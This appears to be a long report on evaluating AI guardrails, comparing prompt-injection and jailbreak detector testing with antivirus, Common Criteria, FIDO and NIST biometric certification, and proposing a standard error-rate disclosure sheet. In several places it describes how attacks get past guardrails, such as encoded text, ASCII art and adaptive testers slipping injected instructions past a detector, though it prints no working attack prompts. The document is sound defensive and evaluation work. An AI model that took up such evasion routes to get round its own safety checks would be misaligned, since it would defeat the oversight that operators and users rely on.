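Whether a prompt counts as an attack depends on its context. In one of SecureIQLab's scenarios, a user quotes malicious-looking text for analysis, and the guardrail should let it through. The same words sent as an instruction would be an attack. In the AMTSO draft, an agent's bulk export of company data is legitimate if an authorized user sends it to an approved internal destination. The tester therefore has to consider the application, the user's authority and the operator's policy when labeling a prompt. A lab can publish error rates for a banking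 assistant with stated rules, but those rates may not hold for a translation tool.

Antivirus labs also face disputed cases, such as adware that some users install on purpose. AV-Comparatives leaves some questionable tools out of its false-alarm count, and VB100 lets the vendor advise on how its product should treat grey-area files. Neither approach would work as well for guardrails, because a much larger share of cases is disputed. Check Point could argue that many of Lakera Guard's flags on disguised harmless requests were correct. Leaving such prompts out would hide the products' main weakness, and letting each vendor choose the labels would make the results impossible to compare.

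Attacks on agents are the closest match to malware, because a tester can watch what happens. Under AMTSO's draft, an attack is normally valid only if it causes harm when the guardrail is off. This check is equivalent to running a suspected malware file, and it settles many disputes about labels. But the result depends on the model behind the agent. In published tests, 0.2% of single injection attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5, so a lab using that model would need about 500 attempts to find one valid attack. A lab using a weaker model would find more, but some of them would pose no danger to a buyer whose model resists them. A model update during a test can also make a valid attack harmless.

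Clean samples are also easier to collect for antivirus tests than for tests of AI safety tools. Anyone can download legitimate software, and a lab can reuse its collection for every product. Real prompts contain personal data, and a hospital's ordinary traffic is very different from a programming assistant's. A lab could probably assemble 100,000 harmless prompts for a few common applications, but a buyer with an unusual application would still have to test on its own logs.

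Malware authors also disguise their work. Virus Bulletin points out that the same malware can be repackaged into a million forms, and that an antivirus program may still recognize it when it unpacks itself and runs. If a guardrail doesn't recognize an attack in the user's prompt, it has a second chance to catch it only if it also checks the agent's actions, because the agent still has to send the money however the attacker words the request.

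## What Common Criteria and biometric certification measure

Antivirus labs count misses and false alarms, but a product can earn a respected security certificate under Common Criteria (the international standard ISO/IEC 15408) without anyone measuring either. A laboratory checks that the product provides a stated set of security functions. Certification for biometric products, which recognize people by features such as fingerprints or faces, instead limits how often the product can be wrong.

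### What a Common Criteria laboratory checks

The vendor writes a security target, a document that describes the product, the threats it should resist and the functions that resist them. The laboratory evaluates the product against that document. Governments and industry groups write protection profiles, which set out the threats and required protections for a type of product, such as smartcards. A vendor can base its security target on a profile or write its own.

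Evaluation assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7, describe how closely the laboratory examines the product and its design. Securosis, a security research firm, says EAL1 means "functionally tested". According to the University of Texas at Austin's lecture slides *Common Criteria Evaluations*, the design documents can all be informal at EAL4, while EAL7 requires formal, mathematical descriptions of the requirements, functions and high-level design.

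Suppose guardrail A is certified at EAL4 and catches 50% of attacks, while guardrail B is certified at EAL2 and catches 95%. Both vendors promised in their security targets that the product screens every prompt, records every verdict and lets only an administrator change the threshold. The laboratory confirmed these claims for both products, but examined A's design more thoroughly. A buyer therefore has better evidence for A than for B that an ordinary user can't switch it off. The levels don't show that B catches far more attacks, because neither vendor put a detection rate in its security target.

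A product with a high evaluation assurance level (EAL) can still have security holes. Windows Server 2003 received an EAL4+ certificate in February 2008, and Microsoft had to fix a critical vulnerability later that year. According to the Texas slides, a government that issues a certificate is expressing its belief that the laboratory conducted the evaluation properly.

### The economic criticism

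In the earlier American scheme, known as the Orange Book, government engineers examined products. This often took two to three years, so certified products lagged well behind the market. Under Common Criteria, commercial laboratories evaluate products at the lower assurance levels. Governments license these laboratories, but vendors choose and pay them. Anderson and Fuloria (2009) argue in *Certification and Evaluation* that vendors will choose the least demanding laboratory. They knew of no laboratory that had lost its licence, however many vulnerabilities later appeared in products it had evaluated.

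Vendors can also narrow the scope of an evaluation. Microsoft had Windows NT evaluated for computers without disks, a setup that few customers used. IBM's 4758, a device that protects cryptographic keys, was the first product to get the top rating under FIPS 140, a similar US scheme. Anderson and his colleagues extracted keys from it by attacking its software. Most of IBM's customers hadn't realized that the rating covered only the hardware.

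Even a suitable scope doesn't help if the tests leave out important attacks. American standards for high-security locks specified how long a lock must resist picking, but they didn't cover bumping, in which a burglar strikes a specially cut key to jolt the pins out of the way. Most of these locks were easy to bump open. Anderson and Fuloria say that the vendors had in effect written the standards to cover the threats they could handle.

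Some claims of certification are weaker than they sound. Banks described the card readers used in shops as "Common Criteria Evaluated" and relied on a profile that required tampering with one reader to cost at least $25,000. Penetration tests showed that the two most common models were trivial to hack. No government had certified the readers, and the banks' trade association, which had paid for the evaluations, kept the results and the laboratory's name secret. A guardrail buyer who sees a similar phrase should ask for the certificate and the security target.

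Anderson and Fuloria argue that a certificate is informative only if a good vendor can get it more cheaply than a bad one. Ben Edelman found in 2006 that websites with a privacy seal from TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be malicious as random websites, presumably because buying the seal cost less than behaving well. Common Criteria has a related weakness, because much of the cost is documentation, which a vendor has to produce whether the product is good or bad. In Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007), Symantec's director of product certification said that "we're just going through the motions."

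### The reply and the shared profiles

Jackson's *The Common Criteria* (2007) adapts Churchill to sum up research by the computer scientist Richard Smith, calling Common Criteria the worst evaluation scheme "except for all others that have been tried." *Common Criteria*, a mirror of Wikipedia's article, attributes the narrow scope to the cost of examining everything. Buyers can check the scope themselves. A reader of Shostack + Friends' *Common Criteria* (2004) complained that vendors define their own targets, but welcomed the publication of those targets because it made "a real evaluation" possible.

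Governments have since reduced vendors' freedom to choose the scope. Under a 2014 agreement, participating countries recognize each other's certificates mainly when the laboratory used a shared "collaborative" protection profile, and recognize others only up to EAL2. Vendors who use the same profile have to meet the same requirements, which makes their certificates much easier to compare.

A shared profile addresses the complaint about scope, but whoever writes it has a lot of influence. In the late 1990s, the French government wrote a profile for digital tachographs, the devices that record truck drivers' hours, that suited French suppliers. The British government had considered the French proposals insecure, but an English laboratory evaluated the profile, and Britain approved it rather than discredit its own laboratories. If guardrail vendors wrote a profile on their own, they could list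 only the attacks their products already catch.

Checking a guardrail's functions is still useful, because an attacker who can raise the detection threshold or turn off the product doesn't need to evade its detector. A test of error rates wouldn't reveal that weakness.

### How biometric tests count errors

A face recognition system gives two photos a similarity score and declares a match if the score is above a threshold. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system accepts. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two photos of the same person that it rejects. Raising the threshold lowers the first rate and raises the second. A false match can let an intruder in, which is similar to a guardrail missing an attack on a chatbot. A false non-match locks out the rightful user, which is similar to a guardrail blocking a legitimate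 request.

These rates assume that nobody is trying to cheat. An attacker might show the camera a mask or press a gelatin copy of someone's finger on the sensor, which biometric specialists call a presentation attack. The standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 defines two error rates for detectors of such attacks:

- The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks of a given type that the detector classifies as genuine. It corresponds to a guardrail's miss rate.
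- The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine presentations that the detector classifies as attacks. It corresponds to the false-positive rate.

As with guardrails, a buyer needs both rates. The standard also defines a rate for complete systems, the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR). An attack counts towards this rate only if the fake gets past the detector and matches the victim.

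ISO/IEC 30107-3 defines these measures but leaves others to set the pass marks. The test laboratory iBeta allowed at most 1% of attacks to succeed in its second-level test, which used five types of fake costing up to $300 each in materials (iBeta, *ISO PAD and FIDO Testing Comparison 2022*, 2022). The claim "Tested to ISO/IEC 30107-3" is therefore incomplete without the pass mark and the types of attack.

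### The FIDO Alliance's pass marks

The FIDO Alliance, an industry association that promotes login without passwords, certifies biometric components for devices such as phones. Accredited laboratories test the products. The alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) gives the limits for version 4.1, which its *Resource Documentation* lists as active.

| | BioLevel 1 | BioLevel 1+ | BioLevel 2 | BioLevel 2+ |
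|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects in the accuracy test | 25 | 245 | 25 | 245 |
| Highest false accept rate | 1% | 0.01% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Highest false reject rate | 7% | 5% | 7% | 5% |
| Subjects in the attack test | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Highest IAPAR for each type of fake | 15% | 15% | 7% | 7% |

One passage in the requirements instead assigns the 0.01% limit to BioLevels 2 and 2+, but FIDO's worked statistics and a certificate issued to Elan both match the table. Biometric Update's *Elan gets Level 2 FIDO Biometric Component Certification from Fime* reports that the company's fingerprint reader had a false accept rate of 0% against a limit of 1%, and a false reject rate of 3.6% against a limit of 7%.

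False accepts and false rejects are like false matches and false non-matches, except that FIDO counts them per transaction, which can include several attempts. If the sensor can't read a genuine user's finger in any of those attempts, the laboratory counts a false reject, because the user would be denied access. If it can't read a fake, the attack counts as failed, because the attacker would also be denied access.

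The vendor chooses the threshold, and the laboratory must use the same one for all three error rates. A vendor therefore can't advertise the security of a strict setting together with the convenience of a lenient one.

### How much confidence FIDO requires

To meet FIDO's accuracy requirement, the upper end of a one-sided 80% confidence interval for a product's error rate must be below the limit, not just the measured rate. A product whose true rate is exactly at the limit would pass only about one time in five, so FIDO expects vendors to aim for much lower rates.

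If N independent trials produce no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is about 1.61/N at 80% confidence and 3/N at 95%. FIDO compares each of 245 subjects with all the others, which gives 245 × 244 / 2 = 29,890 pairs. If no pair matches, the 80% bound is 0.0054%. For fingerprints, several fingers from one person can count as separate subjects, so 123 people are enough.

The pairs aren't independent, because one unusual finger could match many others. To account for this, the laboratory uses bootstrapping when errors occur. It draws at least 1,000 new samples from its data, picking subjects at random and allowing repeats, and calculates the false accept rate in each. In FIDO's simulation with 298,900 comparisons, a product could make 23 errors and still meet the 0.01% limit at 80% confidence, but only 17 at 95% confidence.

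BioLevels 1 and 2 rely more on the vendor, which must submit its own test data showing a false accept rate of at most 0.01%. The laboratory checks whether its results are consistent with that claim. This check is weak because 25 subjects with ten transactions each give the laboratory only about 6,000 comparisons. If the errors were independent, a product with three times the claimed error rate would have about a one-in-six chance of producing no false accepts.

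### Why each type of fake has its own limit

FIDO's attack test uses 14 types of fake. For fingerprints, these could include Play-Doh, wood glue and two gelatin recipes. The laboratory makes one fake of each type for each of 15 subjects and presents it ten times, or 150 attacks per type. To pass, a product can accept at most ten of the 150 at BioLevel 2 and at most 22 at BioLevel 1.

FIDO applies its 15% limit for BioLevel 1 to each type of fake separately. A sensor that accepts all 150 attacks made with one gelatin recipe and rejects every other fake therefore fails, even though its average over 2,100 attacks is only 7.1%. Anyone with that recipe could get in every time. When FIDO certifies software that compares a selfie with an identity document, it also limits the average to 4%.

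These limits apply to fairly easy attacks, with fakes that FIDO describes as requiring minimal expertise. FIDO doesn't apply the 80% confidence rule to these fakes, so a product that accepts ten of 150 passes at BioLevel 2 even though its true acceptance rate could plausibly be 11%.

### How NIST compares face recognition systems

NIST tests face recognition continuously. For one-to-one matching, it sets each system's threshold to produce the same false match rate, then reports the false non-match rate. The systems are then equally strict towards impostors, so the one that rejects the fewest genuine users is the most accurate on the test photos. NIST doesn't set a pass mark for these tests, and its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) warns that naming a product doesn't imply endorsement.

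NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016), a page it still updates, allows developers to submit a new version of an algorithm every four months. Each version has its own number and results, so a buyer can check whether a published result belongs to the version on sale. For example, version 020 from the developer ROC placed fourth on police mugshots, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

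NIST also breaks results down by group in *FRTE Demographics*, which sets one threshold per system to give an overall false match rate of 0.003%. It then measures that rate separately across five regions of birth, five age groups and two sexes, and lists the best and worst groups and the ratio of their rates. Separate results for false non-matches matter because the causes differ. Underexposed photos of people with dark skin can cause false non-matches, while false matches can be more common in a group underrepresented in the training data, even when the photos are excellent.

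NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) covered 189 algorithms and 18.27 million images, and NIST reported that accuracy differed between demographic groups for most of the algorithms. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) describes the gaps in the September 2026 results as persistent.

### Reading one current result

Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification* summarizes NIST's results for one of the company's own systems, neurotechnology-021, as of 19 October 2026. The next table compares the system's false non-match rates with those of the best competitor and the median developer. The last column gives the rates for an earlier version in March 2023.

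| Photos compared | Fixed false match rate | This system | Best competitor | Median | Earlier version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mugshots | 0.001% | 0.22% | 0.20% | 0.44% | 0.23% |
| Mugshots at least 12 years apart | 0.001% | 0.23% | 0.19% | 0.61% | 0.27% |
| Visa and border photos | 0.0001% | 0.19% | 0.14% | 0.78% | 0.27% |
| The same, with heads turned 45 degrees or more | 0.0001% | 0.96% | 0.24% | 3.85% | 1.50% |
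| Two border photos | 0.0001% | 0.35% | 0.28% | 4.70% | 0.49% |
| Border and kiosk photos | 0.001% | 3.78% | 3.34% | 13.17% | 5.19% |

At the threshold in the last row, the system wrongly accepts one in 100,000 comparisons between different people. If 10,000 travellers each had one kiosk photo compared with a border photo of similar quality, the system would wrongly reject about 378 of them at that threshold, and the median system would wrongly reject about 1,317.

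The mugshot and kiosk rows use the same fixed false match rate, but the system makes 17 times as many errors on kiosk photos. Its 0.22% error rate on mugshots would therefore mislead an airport choosing a system for its kiosks. In the fourth row, the system is close to the best competitor on most photos but makes four times as many errors when heads are turned, a weakness that an average could hide.

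Readers can also compare results from different sources. Biometric Update reports that Iris ID's system had a false non-match rate of 1.08% when comparing pairs of border photos at a false match rate of 0.0001%. Neurotechnology's 0.35% was measured on the same kind of photos at the same false match rate, so its system rejected about a third as many genuine matches. Currently, no two guardrail vendors advertise results that can be compared this way.

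### What guardrail testers can copy

NIST fixes one error rate and compares systems on the other. Doing the same for guardrails would answer questions that published tests leave open. In BELLS-O, for example, GPT-5.2 caught more jailbreaks than GPT-5 mini but also flagged more harmless prompts, so the results don't show which is the better detector.

NIST fixes the rate of errors that let the wrong person in, so the strict equivalent for a guardrail would be to fix its miss rate. Fixing the false-positive rate is more practical because harmless prompts are plentiful and a company usually knows how many customers it is willing to block. A miss rate changes with every new kind of attack. But a fixed false-positive rate makes products comparable only if the tester uses the same harmless prompts for all of them, as NIST does with photos.

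If a guardrail has no setting close to the chosen rate, the tester can report the best setting that stays below it, even if that setting catches nothing.

The false-positive rate also needs a breakdown by group. If a guardrail flags 0.5% of harmless English prompts and 10.5% of harmless prompts in other languages, and 95% of harmless prompts are in English, the overall rate is a respectable 1%, but the product would be very annoying for customers who write in other languages.

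FIDO's separate limits for each type of attack would suit guardrails at least as well. In the test by Palit and Woods, LLM Guard caught nearly all the attacks from one program but few of those from another, and an attacker who learns this will use the second program.

Testers can publish their methods and still keep their test data secret. FIDO's laboratories tell vendors well in advance how to make the fakes. But a vendor of software that runs on ordinary phones must give the laboratory exclusive control of a copy, and the vendor can't receive or keep the test images. A guardrail tester could likewise publish the attack types with a few examples and run the real test on a copy that can't send prompts back to the vendor. This would be harder for products that change daily, because the vendor could update the product about 120 times before a retest four months later.

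### Where the comparison breaks down

A face match is correct if both photos show the same person. The airport, the vendor and NIST all agree on that, even though records can contain mistakes. Harmful content has no such shared standard, because the right label depends on the application and its operator's policy.

Collecting enough data is also harder. FIDO gets nearly 30,000 comparisons from 245 subjects because it can compare each one with all the others. Each harmless prompt gives only one trial, so a tester would need about 16,100 of them, with no false alarms, to support a false-positive rate below 0.01% at FIDO's 80% confidence.

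Attackers also work faster with text than with biometrics. Someone has to mould a gelatin finger to fool a fingerprint reader, but a program can reword a prompt thousands of times in an hour, so a fixed list of attack types will go out of date sooner for text. FIDO requires its certified selfie-checking products to limit users to five transactions, but chatbot users can often avoid such limits by opening new accounts.

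Some guardrail tasks are closer to biometrics than others because their correct results are easier to establish. A tester who plants invented customers' card numbers in a set of documents knows where they are. Attacks on agents can also have a clear outcome, such as money reaching the wrong account. FIDO's laboratories check that each fake is good enough to work, for example by trying it on a system without attack detection. AMTSO's draft similarly has testers check attacks with the guardrail off. Fixed pass marks would be easiest to defend for tasks with clear results. For harmful content, anyone setting a pass mark would have to name the policy behind the labels.

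## A standard error-rate disclosure for AI safety tools

A guardrail vendor could publish its error rates on a disclosure sheet, a standard form that also describes the test behind them. No standards body appears to have adopted one. The sheet set out here combines fields already used separately in guardrail tests, product certification and government guidance. Some of its details, such as how long a result stays valid, are matters of judgement.

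### Which product, at which settings

The sheet starts with the product's version and the dates of the test, because some guardrails change daily. If the guardrail depends on a language model, the vendor gives that model's version too. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) studies guardrails that read a model's internal state, comparing their false-positive rates before and after the model changes while the guardrail's threshold stays fixed. If the rate shifts, the old sheet no longer describes the product, even though the vendor hasn't changed the guardrail.

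The sheet should then list the settings: the threshold, the detectors that were on, and the context the tool received. SecureIQLab tests each product at its vendor's recommended defaults and discloses any departure from them, and the same rule would be sensible for the sheet. Lakera Guard shows why settings matter. Lakera advertises a false-positive rate of 0.1% to 0.2%. In *Gate AI on the Public Prompt-Injection Leaderboard* (2026), Constellation Network, which sells the rival guardrail Gate AI, attributes that figure to Lakera's own benchmark, with the product calibrated for each customer. Waibl and colleagues measured a false-positive rate of 20.3% on plain everyday requests at the default policy.

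The vendor also has to state what counts as one item. Some detectors split a long document into pieces and flag the whole document if any piece scores above the threshold. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) calculates that if such a detector splits harmless 2,000-word documents into 402 pieces each and wrongly flags 1% of pieces, it will flag 98% of the documents. For an agent, the most useful unit may be a whole task. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) ran 15 prompt injection detectors on harmless text returned by an agent's tools. One detector, ProtectAI v2, flagged 30.1% of the individual outputs. Because a single flag can stop a task, it would have blocked 69.1% of the tasks.

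### What the test contained

The vendor gives the rule for labelling an item harmful, with a few borderline examples and their labels. Without the rule, a buyer can't tell an error from a disagreement about what counts as harmful. *GLiGuard* (2026), which presents a new guardrail, reports that many of the guardrail's apparent false positives were items the benchmark labelled safe but that arguably deserved a flag. The developers had a reason to judge their own product's mistakes generously, but a reader with the labelling rule and some examples could check their judgement.

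The rule should also make clear whether "detection" means recognizing an attack or preventing harm. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of jailbreak detectors, checked the labels in two public test sets by hand and found that they didn't reliably track actionable harm. It therefore treats its detection rates as the share of attack prompts caught, not the share of harmful answers prevented.

If a language model did the labelling, the vendor has to describe that model's work too. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) proposes eight disclosures for anyone who publishes a jailbreak success rate. They include the exact name of the grading model, the full text of its instructions, and the number of items it placed in each class. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises checking a model's grades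 against human judgements on a representative sample.

For both the attacks and the harmless items, the vendor lists the sources, the number of items and the number of separate requests behind them. Vendors tend to describe their attacks in more detail, but the harmless items can change the result just as much. In Liu's test, ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 30.1% of harmless tool outputs in one set and 66.9% in another. Its maker could truthfully advertise a false-positive rate of 0.5%, yet an agent protected by it would be almost unusable. PIGuard, another detector, gave its highest possible score to the tool message "Password updated."

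### Overlap with training data

A good score may come from a test that resembles the product's training data. At a false-positive rate of 1%, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA, a public benchmark of attacks in emails, tables and coding questions, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo, which consists of tool outputs. Liu found 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs in PIGuard's training data.

The sheet should describe the kinds of text the vendor trained on as well as any overlap with the test data. PIGuard's training data also contained 53 of the 62 attacks from a third collection, InjecAgent, but as short prompts. When Liu placed all 62 inside tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the attacks in its training data and 55.8% of the rest. The form of the training text mattered more than the attack itself. Liu could check only two of the 15 detectors because too little had been published about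 the others.

Once a test affects sales, vendors will tune their products to it. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, a NIST draft on AI evaluation cites Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure can stop being a good one when it becomes a target. The sheet reduces this problem by basing the main result on unpublished attacks and reporting any results from public datasets in a separate row. A large gap between the two rows suggests the product may have been tuned to the public attacks. This works only if someone other than the vendor holds the unpublished set, because a vendor that tests its own product can keep adjusting it until it does well on those attacks too.

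### Detection at 1% and 0.1% false positives

The main result is the detection rate at two fixed false-positive rates, much as NIST compares face recognition systems at a fixed false match rate. The sheet gives both detection rates because products may rank differently on each.

Overall scores can hide differences between detectors at low false-positive rates. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) compares two prompt injection detectors that score 0.9985 and 0.9979 on a common summary measure, where 1 is perfect. When the comparison covers only false-positive rates below 10%, they score 0.850 and 0.937, so the detector that was slightly behind is clearly ahead. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* argues that F1 at a default threshold of 0.5 reflects where the threshold sits rather than how well the detector separates attacks from harmless text.

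A threshold that gives 1% false positives on one set of prompts may give a different rate on another. *Beyond AUROC* sets thresholds once on 200 prompts from a curated collection and once on prompts from real users, then measures the rate each threshold produces on separate prompts. Vendors should do the same and report the measured rate next to the target. Liu instead chose each threshold on the same harmless items used for the final measurement, and acknowledges that this favours the detectors.

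Some vendors won't be able to fill in both rows. OpenAI tested its prompt injection guardrail on 500 harmless samples, so a single false positive would be a rate of 0.2%. A vendor with a test that small should write "not established" in the 0.1% row.

Other products have no adjustable threshold. *TWGuard* (2026) notes that guardrails built on language models typically return a verdict rather than a score. Researchers who can see the probability the model gave each verdict can reconstruct a score, but most customers can't. The vendor of such a product reports the single pair of rates that customers will get, and marks a fixed-rate row "not available" if the product can't get below the rate set for that row.

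### Results by attack, language and traffic

An average can hide a group of users or attacks for which the product barely works. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) ran 669,280 requests for misinformation through several safety classifiers. Llama Guard 3 flagged fewer than 10% of the requests in Igbo, but often more than 30% of those in other languages. The sheet therefore reports detection rates by attack type and language, and false-positive rates by language and type of harmless traffic.

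Publishing weak spots could help attackers, but anyone who can download a product or open an account can find them with a few hundred prompts, and researchers already publish many of them. Buyers need the same information to decide where to add a second safeguard. To limit the risk, the sheet names broad types of attack and leaves out the prompts that worked. When testers discover a new weakness, they can give the vendor time to fix it before publication, as SecureIQLab plans to do with vulnerabilities.

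The objection is stronger when attackers get few tries, as with a bank that locks an account after three flags, or when nobody has a fix for the attack. ASCII art, for example, got past nearly every system in BELLS-O. In these cases, the public sheet could give the lowest detection rate without naming the attack, and the vendor could show customers the full breakdown in confidence. That would keep some useful information from independent researchers, so it should be an exception.

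### Uncertainty, speed and adaptive attacks

Each rate needs a 95% confidence interval that accounts for test cases that are variants of the same request. For example, the 17% miss rate that Anthropic reported for Claude Code's automated check comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

For latency, the vendor gives the median and the 95th percentile, the time within which 95% of checks finish. Constellation Network reports that Gate AI has a median latency of 53 milliseconds and a 95th percentile of 571, because about a tenth of requests go to a slower second stage. The mean of 104 milliseconds doesn't describe either the fast or the slow requests well. The vendor also lists the cost per 1,000 items in the same row, with the item length and, for software the customer runs, the hardware.

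Results from testers who adapt their attacks go in a separate row, with the hours they spent, what they could see and how many tries they had. Liu treats detection rates on fixed public attacks as upper bounds, since an attacker who targets a particular detector would lower them.

### Who tested, who paid and when the result expires

A single unconfirmed result deserves less trust than one that someone else has reproduced. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results for AI models. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. When several organizations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time. These results are for models, not guardrails, but there is little reason to expect guardrail vendors to agree more closely. The sheet names who chose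 the prompts, who ran the test and who paid for it, and states whether the vendor could have withheld the result.

The last field is an expiry date. A sheet for a hosted product could expire after three months, or sooner if the vendor changes the detector, its threshold or the underlying model. Lakera Guard's false-positive rate on plain requests rose by more than four percentage points in about six months, so six months seems too long. A vendor that updates daily can't issue a new sheet every day, but it could rerun the same test each month and publish all the results over time. A sheet for a downloadable model that never changes could last a year, since only the attacks and the buyers' traffic change.

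An expiry date partly addresses the complaint that published numbers go stale, because buyers know when to stop relying on them. It doesn't help with attacks invented after the test but before the expiry date.

### A filled-in sheet

The next table is a sheet for an invented guardrail, Product A. Where an entry has two rates, the first is for the setting that targets 1% false positives and the second is for the one that targets 0.1%.

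| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| **The tick it replaces** | **"Prompt injection: yes"** |
| Version and test dates | 4.2; 2 to 6 November 2026 |
| Settings | Injection detector only. It receives the user's request and the full text of each item. One item is one email or one tool output. |
| What counts as harmful | Text telling the model to do something that neither the user nor the operator wants. Attacks quoted for analysis count as harmless. |
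| Attacks | 1,000 unpublished attacks, each based on a different request |
| Harmless items | 5,000 English emails, 2,000 emails in other languages and 3,000 tool outputs, with a separate 10,000 for setting thresholds |
| Training overlap | None found. The vendor trained on emails and chat prompts, but not on tool outputs. |
| Detection at 1% | 84% (interval 82% to 86%); actual false-positive rate 1.1% (0.9% to 1.3%) |
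| Detection at 0.1% | 72% (69% to 75%); actual false-positive rate 0.12% (0.07% to 0.21%) |
| Detection by attack type | Plain instructions 97% / 90%; fake messages from the operator 85% / 70%; encoded text 50% / 30% |
| Detection by traffic | English emails 95% / 85%; other emails 70% / 50%; tool outputs 80% / 70% |
| False positives by traffic | English emails 0.2% / 0.02%; other emails 0.8% / 0.1%; tool outputs 2.8% / 0.3% |
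| Latency and cost | Median 45 ms, 95th percentile 320 ms; $0.20 per 1,000 items |
| Adaptive testing | Two testers with 40 hours each, who saw only "blocked" or "allowed", got 14 of 20 malicious instructions past the 1% setting. |
| Tester and funding | An outside laboratory chose the items and ran the test. The vendor paid a fixed fee and couldn't withhold the result. |
| Expiry | 6 February 2027, or the next change to the detector |

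The tick is accurate, but the sheet contains several facts that could change a buyer's mind. The product misses half of encoded attacks even at its stricter setting. It also raises 14 times as many false alarms on tool outputs as on English emails, probably because the vendor didn't train it on tool outputs.

### The same tick for two buyers

Suppose Product B has the same box ticked, and the same laboratory tests it on the same items. Its overall detection rate is 89% at the 1% setting and 62% at the 0.1% setting.

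An online shop's assistant sorts a million English emails a day, of which 100 contain injections. A false positive hides a customer's message, so the shop chooses the 0.1% setting. A bank's agent reads 20,000 tool outputs a day. An employee checks anything the guardrail flags, so the bank can accept more false positives and chooses the 1% setting.

| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| **Shop: English emails at the 0.1% setting** | | |
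| Detection rate | 85% | 50% |
| False-positive rate | 0.02% | 0.12% |
| Harmless emails flagged per day | 200 | 1,200 |
| **Bank: tool outputs at the 1% setting** | | |
| Detection rate | 80% | 95% |
| False-positive rate | 2.8% | 0.5% |
| Harmless outputs flagged per day | 560 | 100 |

The shop should buy Product A and the bank Product B. The shop's evidence on false positives is thin, because the laboratory saw only one false positive from A and six from B on 5,000 English emails. The difference in detection is far too large to be due to chance.

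The ranking of real products can also change with the benchmark. In Liu's test, a detector from Horizon-Labs caught 37.7% of the injections in BIPIA, far fewer than PIGuard did, but 82.2% of those in AgentDojo, where it caught far more than PIGuard. A company protecting an email assistant might still hesitate to choose PIGuard despite its higher score on BIPIA, because PIGuard's training data included BIPIA inputs and the company's own emails may look different.

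A hurried buyer may read only the top line. If the shop looked only at overall detection at the 1% setting, it would see 84% for A and 89% for B and choose the wrong product. Leaving out any combined score and printing the two settings together both help a little. Reuel and colleagues built separate views of their cards for researchers and policy readers, and an online version of the sheet could similarly ask for the buyer's traffic and language before showing any rates. The sheet's design can't stop a vendor from advertising only its best row, but a rule requiring advertisements to quote both error rates and link to the full sheet would make this easier to catch.

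### Formats already in use

Vendors and testers already publish most of these fields, but no format has them all. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Benchmarks & Model Cards* describes its machine-readable records of guardrail scores. Each record lists the dataset's revision, how its labels translate into "harmful" and "harmless", the metric, the threshold policy and the software that ran the test. Mozilla.ai's software compares two scores only if all of these match. A separate flag shows whether the developer trained on the dataset. In the documentation's example, a free detector from Deepset has an F1 of 0.91 on a dataset that Deepset also used for training.

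The next table compares those records with OpenAI's results for its prompt injection guardrail, Constellation Network's article on Gate AI, and BELLS-O.

| Field | *Benchmarks & Model Cards* | OpenAI | Constellation Network | Waibl and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version and date | Dataset revision only | Model name, no date | Publication date only | Model names; no version for Lakera Guard |
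| Settings | Threshold policy | Model, but not the threshold for each rate | One threshold for all datasets | Yes |
| What counts as harmful | Label mapping | List of what it flags | Labels of public datasets | Yes |
| Sources and sizes | Dataset name | 1,000 synthetic samples | 16 datasets, 12,111 items | Yes |
| Training overlap | Yes-or-no flag | No | Several checks | Compares new prompts with existing ones |
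| Detection at a fixed rate | Not required | At 1% | At 1% | No |
| Breakdown | No | No | By dataset | By harm and attack type |
| Intervals | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Latency and cost | No | Latency | Latency | Both |
| Adaptive testing | No | No | No | No |
| Tester and funding | Source of each score | Own test | Own test | Yes |
| Expiry | No | No | No | No |

BELLS-O measures detection rate, false-positive rate, latency and cost, which cover what a buyer most needs, but it doesn't report detection at a fixed false-positive rate. OpenAI does, and its default model catches 98.6% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. But half of OpenAI's samples are attacks, all of them are synthetic, and OpenAI doesn't break down which kinds of attack the model misses.

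Constellation Network's article comes closest to a full sheet from a vendor. It reports that Gate AI catches about 95% of attacks with false positives limited to 1% across all datasets combined. The false-positive rate was 2.06% on harmless prompts that resemble attacks, and the article names the dataset on which Gate AI does worst. It also describes a weakness in its headline figure, which is that Constellation Network trained part of the product on other items from the same 16 datasets. When it left out each dataset in turn during training, the F1 fell from 97.4% to 94.6%. The comparison with Lakera Guard is less even than it looks because Constellation Network had fitted its product to those datasets and took Lakera's scores from other people's tests.

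Some research papers on guardrails report the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate alongside the usual F1 score. *ExpGuard* (2026) reports that its guardrail for finance, healthcare and law catches 86.2% of harmful prompts at a false-positive rate of 1%. AI laboratories sometimes publish both error rates for their own classifiers, as Anthropic did for Claude Code's check. Customers usually can't buy these classifiers separately, which is why Waibl and colleagues left Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers out of BELLS-O.

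### What NIST's guidance covers

On 30 January 2026, CAISI released a draft of NIST AI 800-2, its voluntary guidance on automated benchmark tests of language models, and took comments until 31 March. The international network's best-practice document, dated July 2026, still cites the draft.

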